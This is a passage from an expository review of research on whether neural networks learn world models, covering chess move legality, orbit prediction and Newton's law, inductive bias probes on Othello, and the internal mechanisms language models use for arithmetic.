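In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions were well known, each occurring at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each player. For the rest, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. The table gives the share of illegal answers from two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

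| Model | Well-known | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all gave illegal answers in at least 70% of the scattered positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. Claude's illegal-move rate is inflated because it includes answers that the experimenters' program could not read as moves. These made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of those counted as illegal. Gemini gave almost no unreadable answers, so they barely affect its result. Scattered positions may also be inherently harder, for example if the player to move is more often in check and has few legal moves.

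Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5 a great deal. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and scored an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per scattered position and its average loss was 299, so at most 30% of its moves were illegal. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because every 1,000 reasoning tokens brought a relative improvement of about 23% in well-known positions but only 4% in scattered ones. This explanation is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in illegal moves on boards that the model is very unlikely to have seen.

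Whole games give less information about whether a model knows the rules. In *LLM CHESS* by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), models played 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random, and they could request the board and a list of legal moves at every turn. Models without special training in reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid instruction or move, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Because the legal moves were available on request, many of these losses must reflect trouble following the procedure. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium setting. The Kaggle Game Arena tournament of August 2025 gave models no list of legal moves, and a model that kept making illegal moves could automatically forfeit, according to Jacobs's *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*.

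Accepting an impossible position is even weaker evidence that a model doesn't know the rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a board with a white pawn on g1, a square that a white pawn can never reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models estimated which side was winning. Stockfish also returned an estimate, even though it has the rules of chess programmed into it.

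## Planetary orbits: whether a good predictor has found the law of gravitation

The board game and taxi studies tested whether a network tracked the state to which known rules apply. Planetary motion also raises the question of whether a network has learned the rules themselves, because two quite different methods predict the same positions.

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that a planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer who has fitted the ellipse to past observations can calculate where the planet will be years later, but the ellipse doesn't explain why the planet follows it. Isaac Newton later gave the force between two bodies as

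$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also works where no single ellipse fits, for example for a comet that passes close to Jupiter.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has only matched Kepler's ability to predict them or has also found Newton's law of gravitation. Three of the four researchers had worked on the Manhattan study.

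### Training on simulated orbits

The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of these bodies every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

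The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems kept out of training. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming nothing moves when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

This accuracy is not evidence that the network learned Newton's law of gravitation rather than Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on one another, because it is tiny compared with the star's, and calculated every path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. The training orbits are exact ellipses, so a network that fitted ellipses and one that calculated forces could reach the same loss, like the table and the tracker in the lamp example.

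### Asking the network for forces

To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small dataset) for a new task, predicting the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

This failure may have a simpler cause than a missing law of gravitation. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest one in each orbit had a length of 1. Earth's orbit is almost a circle, so its scaled force always points at the sun and has a length close to 1. A learner can predict that force from the planet's position alone, and a model that only fits ellipses also has that position.

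In a larger test, the network learned from 10,000 systems of one star and one planet to predict the strength of the force. The researchers then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches combinations of simple operations for a formula that fits. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
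| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The control was a simple learner that received the true state, including the masses, and predicted each force from the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all these predictions, and the formulas may be what a search returns when there is no clear pattern. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't depend on distance and only take values between 0.54 and 1, whereas true gravity is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance. The table is good evidence that the network had no consistent force law after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that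 it had a different law for each of the five samples.

The control, a simple learner, also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could not work out that mass from the positions, because a planet's path around a much heavier star does not depend on the planet's mass. The planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000. To reduce the problem, the researchers supplied two true forces from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals both masses. The formula for its predictions was $F \propto m_1/e^r$. This is still wrong, but unlike in any formula in the table, the force rises with one of the masses and falls with distance.

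### The same problem for general-purpose language models

Language models are trained on text about Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the problem to three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around its sun, gave the strength of the force at ten of them without saying what the numbers were, and asked for the numbers at the other positions. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas that symbolic regression found for them included distance.

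The test covered only five solar systems, and distance may have mattered little in them. In the prompt shown in the paper, the planet's distance from the sun falls from 27.0 to 25.6 AU over the whole list, so the true force rises by only about 11%. A formula could fit such data fairly well without using distance. The poor predictions show that the models did not recognise the numbers as gravitational forces and apply the law, but the models might still be able to apply it if asked.

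### A test based on how a model learns

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state. Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that covered many such quantities, and based it on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some answers when its data allow several. They argue that a network that has learned a world model should prefer answers that depend only on the state.

They call the test an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations. The experimenters make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on the true state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and collect its answers to new inputs. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the answer to input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. For yes-or-no outputs, the two scores are

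$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states. They resemble the compression and distinction scores from Manhattan, but measure what the network learns next rather than what it already predicts.

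For example, one or three presses leave the lamp on, and two or four leave it off. Each small dataset assigns an arbitrary answer, 0 or 1, to each of the two states and labels some other texts with the answer for their state. The table shows made-up examples of a network's answers for five datasets.

| Dataset | Assigned to on / off | One press | Three presses | Two presses | Four presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
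| 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs share a state, which gives ten comparisons over the five datasets. The answers differ in two of these, for two and four presses in dataset 2 and for one and three presses in dataset 4, so R-IB is 8/10 = 0.8. The inputs in the other four pairs have different states, which gives 20 comparisons. The answers agree in 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 of these for datasets 1 to 5, a total of 12, so D-IB is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

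A learner that tracked the lamp would have an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB would be 0.6, because datasets 3 and 4 happen to assign the same answer to both states. A learner that always answered 1 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale the published scores so that 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than an uninformative model.

For orbits, the outputs are numbers, so the test compares the distances between them. In 100 small datasets, each output was a weighted sum of a planet's position, its velocity and the masses. The network should give similar answers for two inputs whenever a learner that knows the state would. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

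### Walks on a line and Othello games

The same team also applied the test to two systems with a finite number of states. One, which they call a lattice, has a walker that moves at random along a line of two to five positions, and the tokens are left, right and stay. The other is Othello. They compared the transformer with two recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer designs that also keep a running summary (Mamba and Mamba-2). All of them predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights and the second is for one first trained on next-token prediction.

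| Network | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

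On the line, the scores were high for two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a news article on the study, describes the same pattern across its examples, with success on the simplest systems fading quickly as the systems became more complex.

In Othello, next-token training does not seem to have helped the transformer. Its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell. But another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The researchers trained networks on three new questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. Next-token training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. The other four designs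 also improved on every question.

Vafa and colleagues stress that networks with better scores on their test tended to do better on these questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But the transformer's large gain on the first question shows that it had learned something reusable about the board, and the change in its test scores does not reflect this.

The difference may come from how the test assigns outputs. Each board gets its own random output, so two boards that differ in one disc are as likely to have opposite outputs as two that have little in common. The earlier probes and edits showed that Othello-GPT encodes the board square by square. A network with such a code would tend to give similar boards similar outputs, which lowers its D-IB even if the code is perfect. This kind of code is much better suited to counting discs.

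### Legal moves instead of whole boards

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks group states by which next moves are legal, since different boards in Othello can allow the same moves. They split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs whose legal moves differ. If the networks group states this way, the first part should be lower, and it was for all five designs in both systems. For the transformer, the first and second parts were 0.63 and 0.71 on the line, and 0.46 and 0.63 in Othello.

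They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. When a predicted board was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the true one. This suggests that the networks recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves, but it is not decisive, because some wrong discs would leave those moves unchanged anyway.

Next-token training could reward this grouping. On the line of five positions, a random walker at position 2, 3 or 4 moves left, moves right or stays, each with probability 1/3. The best prediction is the same at all three positions, so confusing them does not raise the loss on the next token. Only positions 1 and 5 need different predictions. Likewise, the best prediction in random Othello games depends only on which moves are legal.

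The positions do affect later tokens, since two moves to the right are legal from position 2 but not from position 4. A recurrent network must therefore distinguish these positions in its running summary. Teoh and colleagues argue that a transformer does not need to do this, because it can count again from the whole list of moves at each step. This would fit the results on the line, where the trained transformer had the lowest scores of the five designs.

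The split could also have another explanation. States with the same legal moves are often similar in other ways. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves. A network that encoded the walker's exact position as a point on a line might confuse neighbours more often than distant positions, and would then show the same gap. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than other boards. The grid-walker experiment is a counterexample to the general claim, because its transformers distinguished three points that had the same best prediction of the next step.

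### Changing how the network sees positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network failed because of how its designers had set it up. The first problem was that each of the 7,000 bins begins with its own random vector, so before training the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the bins' true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds.

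The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must have handled them precisely somewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call the poor map a deal breaker because a network cannot calculate gravity without accurate distances. They accept that the network might store the map in a non-linear form. A poor map in the input could still explain why brief fine-tuning failed even to produce arrows that point at the sun.

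They studied the problem with simple waves in one dimension. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the quality of the map followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions.

A network can avoid the trade-off by taking the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this predicted less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. Given 50 true positions, the network might predict that a planet would fall into the sun or fly off within the next 50. They added random noise to the positions in training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions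 than bins at every dataset size they tried.

### From a hundred positions to two

These changes improved the predictor, but it still did not favour forces. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They trained linear probes to read forces and the properties of the ellipse, and took the best result from any layer.

| Context | Force: R² | Ellipse: R² |
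|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network encoded the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the direction the ellipse points when the context was long, and the force when it was short. The change between the two was gradual.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law needs only the planet's place and velocity. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $M$ is the star's mass, then approximately

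$$\mathbf r_{t+1} = 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. A straight line would next bring it to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

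An ellipse with the star at one focus has a different kind of formula. Its points satisfy

$$r = p - e_x x - e_y y$$

where $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are fixed for the whole orbit. Three positions determine these three numbers, and further positions help to average out errors. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, and attribute this to the ellipse method's greater resistance to noise.

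Their evidence for the two kinds of network comes from probes, which can't show that a network uses what it encodes. They did not edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted path bends differently. Each network also scored about 0.9 on the quantities that the other encoded best, so high scores are easy to get in this system. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning tests of Vafa and colleagues, so it is unknown whether a network with a context of two would adapt better to new tasks.

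### Whether fine-tuning hides what a network knows

Another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), argues that fine-tuning changes the representation it is meant to reveal. It recommends linear probes on a network whose parameters stay fixed, and reports that these probes recover an inverse-square law where methods that alter the network fail.

The paper also tests networks trained on simulations of gas and stars. A linear probe recovered the total internal energy in a two-dimensional simulation and in a simulation of a red supergiant star. For a supernova simulation, the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values did not exceed 0.2 for any network, but these networks also predicted the simulation badly.

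The objection is reasonable, since 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could overwrite much of what the network had learned, although a physicist who knew the law of gravitation would not lose it after seeing a few forces. The fine-tuning results are still relevant because they test something different from a probe. A probe on fixed activations can show that information is present, and fine-tuning can show whether the network uses it when it learns something new.

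### Learning the law or being pushed to it

Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer with no built-in formula for gravity plain coordinates, noise and a short context, and it encoded the force almost perfectly. Lemos and others had earlier recovered Newton's law from orbits too, but their network had Newton's laws of motion built in. The new result shows that a transformer can compute gravitational force with much less help.

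But a context of two positions is a strong hint. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the current and previous positions. If they had chosen the context length with the lowest prediction error, it would have been a long one, and they would have obtained a model that fits ellipses. Training for accurate prediction led to the force law only when they withheld the earlier positions needed to fit an ellipse.

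Their simulations were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. $GM$, which sets the strength of the star's pull, was 1 in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. In the original data, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not how strongly the star pulls it, so a network would need at least a third position, and the fix cannot be applied unchanged to the original experiment.

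*From Kepler to Newton* states in its conference abstract that the law is "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions. The experiments do not support a claim that strong. In both studies, every training orbit was an ellipse, so a network could predict the orbits by learning only ellipses. It would need to learn more if the planets were heavy enough to disturb one another, because no fixed ellipse would then predict their positions exactly.

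### Whether an ellipse-fitter has a world model

Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, and that scientific understanding also requires the mechanism that generates the data. A network that fits ellipses does not meet that standard.

It does better under the definition used for the other cases, which is an internal encoding of the state with rules for updating it. For one planet and a fixed star of known mass, the complete state is four numbers, either two coordinates and two components of velocity, or the size, elongation and direction of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Either set can be calculated from the other. Kepler's rule for updating the planet's place is that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A network that used these four numbers and this rule to predict would have a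 world model of that system, but the probes alone do not show that the network with the long context does so.

The two descriptions give different predictions when something changes the orbit. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. Newton's law predicts this from the new mass, while the old ellipse would keep the planet in orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Their network with a context of two would probably fail here as well, because its training data included no star with a different mass and two positions are not enough to show that the pull has changed.

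## Arithmetic: many partial rules in place of one procedure

A network can reach the correct sum in several ways. It could recall a memorised answer, follow a general procedure such as column addition, or combine many rules that each narrow the answer down. Arithmetic is a good test because the correct procedure is familiar and works for numbers of any size, while no network can memorise every sum. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and adding a digit to both numbers multiplies that figure by 100.

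But most of the experiments use smaller numbers. There are only 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and a network with billions of parameters might be able to store them all. High accuracy on such sums is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a procedure, so researchers have to look inside it.

Researchers have mostly studied arithmetic answers that a model gives at once, without written working or a calculator. Many language models have a single token for every whole number up to a few hundred or a thousand, so they must compute an answer such as 158 in one pass through their layers.

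### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models that had received no extra training in arithmetic. The problems had the form "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and a single-token answer. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
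| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

In division, only the whole part of the answer counts. It is 0 in half of the problems, which flatters the two weaker models.

The researchers concentrated on Llama3-8B and first looked for its arithmetic circuit, meaning a small set of components that does the work. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or one layer's neurons with the saved output, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38:

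$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

Here $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ is the same probability after it. If the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

Very few attention heads had a large effect. Three of them take part in all four operations, and each copies one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the "=" sign. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. The neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer at the "=" sign. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only there, and only from about the middle layer onwards.

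To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic problems. They compared the score of the right answer with the highest score of any token, on a scale where the full model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged out gets 0. The circuit got 0.96. This is not the share of problems it answered correctly, because the right answer can score close to the top token without being the top token.

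About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to that operation.

### Rules about ranges, remainders and digits

A neuron adds a vector to the activation, and this vector raises the scores of some tokens more than others. Nikankin and colleagues recorded which problems made each neuron active and which numbers its vector promoted. For many neurons, the promoted numbers matched the problems that made the neuron active.

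| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Some numbers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the sum is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Digit pattern | the tens digit of the sum is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Remainder | the difference is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Equal numbers | a number is subtracted from itself | 0, 000, 006, 002 |

A fifth type occurs only in division and promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example to whether the first is even. Their vectors often promote no sensible answer and seem to supply information to later layers instead. Neurons in the first layer provide even simpler information about each number. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.

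An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. It accepted a match if at least 60% of the problems covered by the rule were among those that activated the neuron most. This criterion is demanding for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that responded at random would match the rule "the first number is even" on about 50% of them.

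### How partial rules can agree on 158

One of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe is strongly active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68 it raises the score of the right answer, but also that of 30 other numbers. Suppose that two further rules of the same general types are active. One favours numbers that end in 8, and the other favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each rule adds one point, some of the candidates score as follows:

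| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 294 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 has the right remainder, so no other number gets three points.

None of these rules requires the exact answer in advance. The first needs only a rough difference, which a weighted sum can provide if the activations encode the sizes of the two numbers. The second needs only the last digits, 6 and 8, because 16 − 8 = 8. The third needs only the remainders when 226 and 68 are divided by 3, which are 1 and 2, and 1 − 2 is equivalent to 2 modulo 3.

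Column subtraction works from right to left and borrows from one column for the next, whereas the three rules can apply in any order and none depends on another's result. Each rule also differs from a memorised answer because it helps with thousands of other problems. In Othello-GPT, researchers found neurons that combine in much the same way to encode who owns each disc.

### Removing the rules

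To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the ones that follow one rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. Accuracy on the covered problems did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer and partly because many neurons miss some of the problems their rule should cover.

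In another test, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to each problem, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules for that problem. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The result held for all four models and was stronger in Llama3-70B than in the two weaker ones.

These tests show that the neurons help solve the kinds of problem they match. The tests are weaker evidence that the neurons work independently. A network with one general method based on last digits and approximate sizes would also contain neurons that respond to last digits and ranges, and removing them would reduce accuracy on the same problems.

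The errors are better explained by how the partial rules' contributions add up than by a missing rule. Across 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's score.

To see how the rules develop, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The rule-following neurons in the final version took on their rules gradually. At each earlier stage, these neurons already supplied an average of 79% of the contribution from all rule-following neurons. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, their analysis starts at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first did arithmetic reasonably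 well. The final version still gets only 30% of additions right, so a model that learns arithmetic better might develop differently.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started with how models encode numbers and found much more order. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

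In all three models, the activation for a number $a$ approximately fits the formula

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^\top \quad\text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine together place them on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers, so that 6, 16 and 26 share a point when $T$ is 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for their combination of one line and four circles.

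They tested whether GPT-J uses this encoding by changing the first number in a problem, inserting an activation for the original number, and measuring how far the score of the original answer rose. The inserted activation was either the complete original or an approximation of it. The next table compares the helix with two other approximations, one using the nine directions that account for most of the variation in the activations and one using a polynomial in $a$.

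| Problem | Complete activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| whole part of $a / 5$ | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $x$, if $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix has only nine entries but preserves most of what the model needs for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. On the other three problems, the nine main directions did better than the helix, so the activations must contain information that the helix misses.

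### Adding by rotation

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, the four circles give:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 2$ | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| $T = 5$ | 72° | 288° | 0° | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
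| $T = 10$ | 216° | 324° | 180° | the sum ends in 5 |
| $T = 100$ | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | the sum is 95 or 195 |

The line then distinguishes 95 from 195. The circle for $T = 100$ could identify the last two digits by itself, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. They are 36° apart on the circle for $T = 10$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because they tolerate small errors, since GPT-J's encoding along the line is too noisy for accurate addition.

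In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the encodings of both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine these encodings into a helix that represents the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert the helix into scores for the possible answers. As in Llama3-8B, few neurons matter, and GPT-J still completed 80% of the problems with only the most important 1% active and the rest set to their average.

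Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the neurons combine the two helices. One possibility is the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

which requires the network to multiply, but they did not find this calculation in the model. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but the method in between could still be a collection of partial rules. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the model that adds best, than in the other two.

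Even in GPT-J, the strongest direction in the encoding follows a straight line up to 99 and then jumps at 100, so the model seems to encode three-digit numbers differently. A general procedure for addition would not need to change at 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers were below 100, and 23% in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, where they went up to 300. The prompts also differed, so larger numbers may not explain the whole gap.

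### An approximate path and an exact one

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and arrives at about 92. The other uses only the last digits. It includes a feature, meaning a recurring pattern of activity, that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

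The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5, because different numbers that share a last digit are at least 10 apart. It also needs no separate step for carrying. In column addition, the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 moves to the tens column, but here the estimate of the total already includes it.

The part that handles last digits is effectively a table. It has only 100 pairs of digits to memorise, yet it applies to sums of any size. The estimate is harder to extend to larger numbers. An error of less than 5 is within 5% of a sum near 100 but within only 0.05% of a sum near 10,000, so larger sums would need either a much more precise estimate or more paths for the middle digits.

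### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the scale at which each group describes the network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate the input to an important neuron with waves. A neuron might, for example, receive an input proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}(a+b-8)\right)$$

The neuron's activation is highest when the sum ends in 8 and lowest when it ends in 3. Nikankin and colleagues would probably list the neuron under the digit pattern "ends in 8". Similarly, a wave with a period of 2 corresponds to a rule about even and odd numbers, and the helix's line can support rules about ranges. The two paths in Claude also resemble a division between this line and the helix's circle for last digits.

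Work by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, also describes addition on circles, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and the circle with period 10 adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which is at the same point as 4. As causal evidence, the researchers steered a model by changing its activations along all the circles at once, but they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. The model's ordinary calculations may therefore depend on the circles less than the steering suggests. The three circles alone cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so another part of the activation has to supply the number's approximate size.

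Other findings are harder to explain with the helix. It has no circle with a period of 3 or 8, yet Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to multiples of 8. A neuron that responds when the two numbers are equal also does not correspond to any position on the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The lost performance may have depended partly on exceptions and local rules that smooth waves cannot describe.

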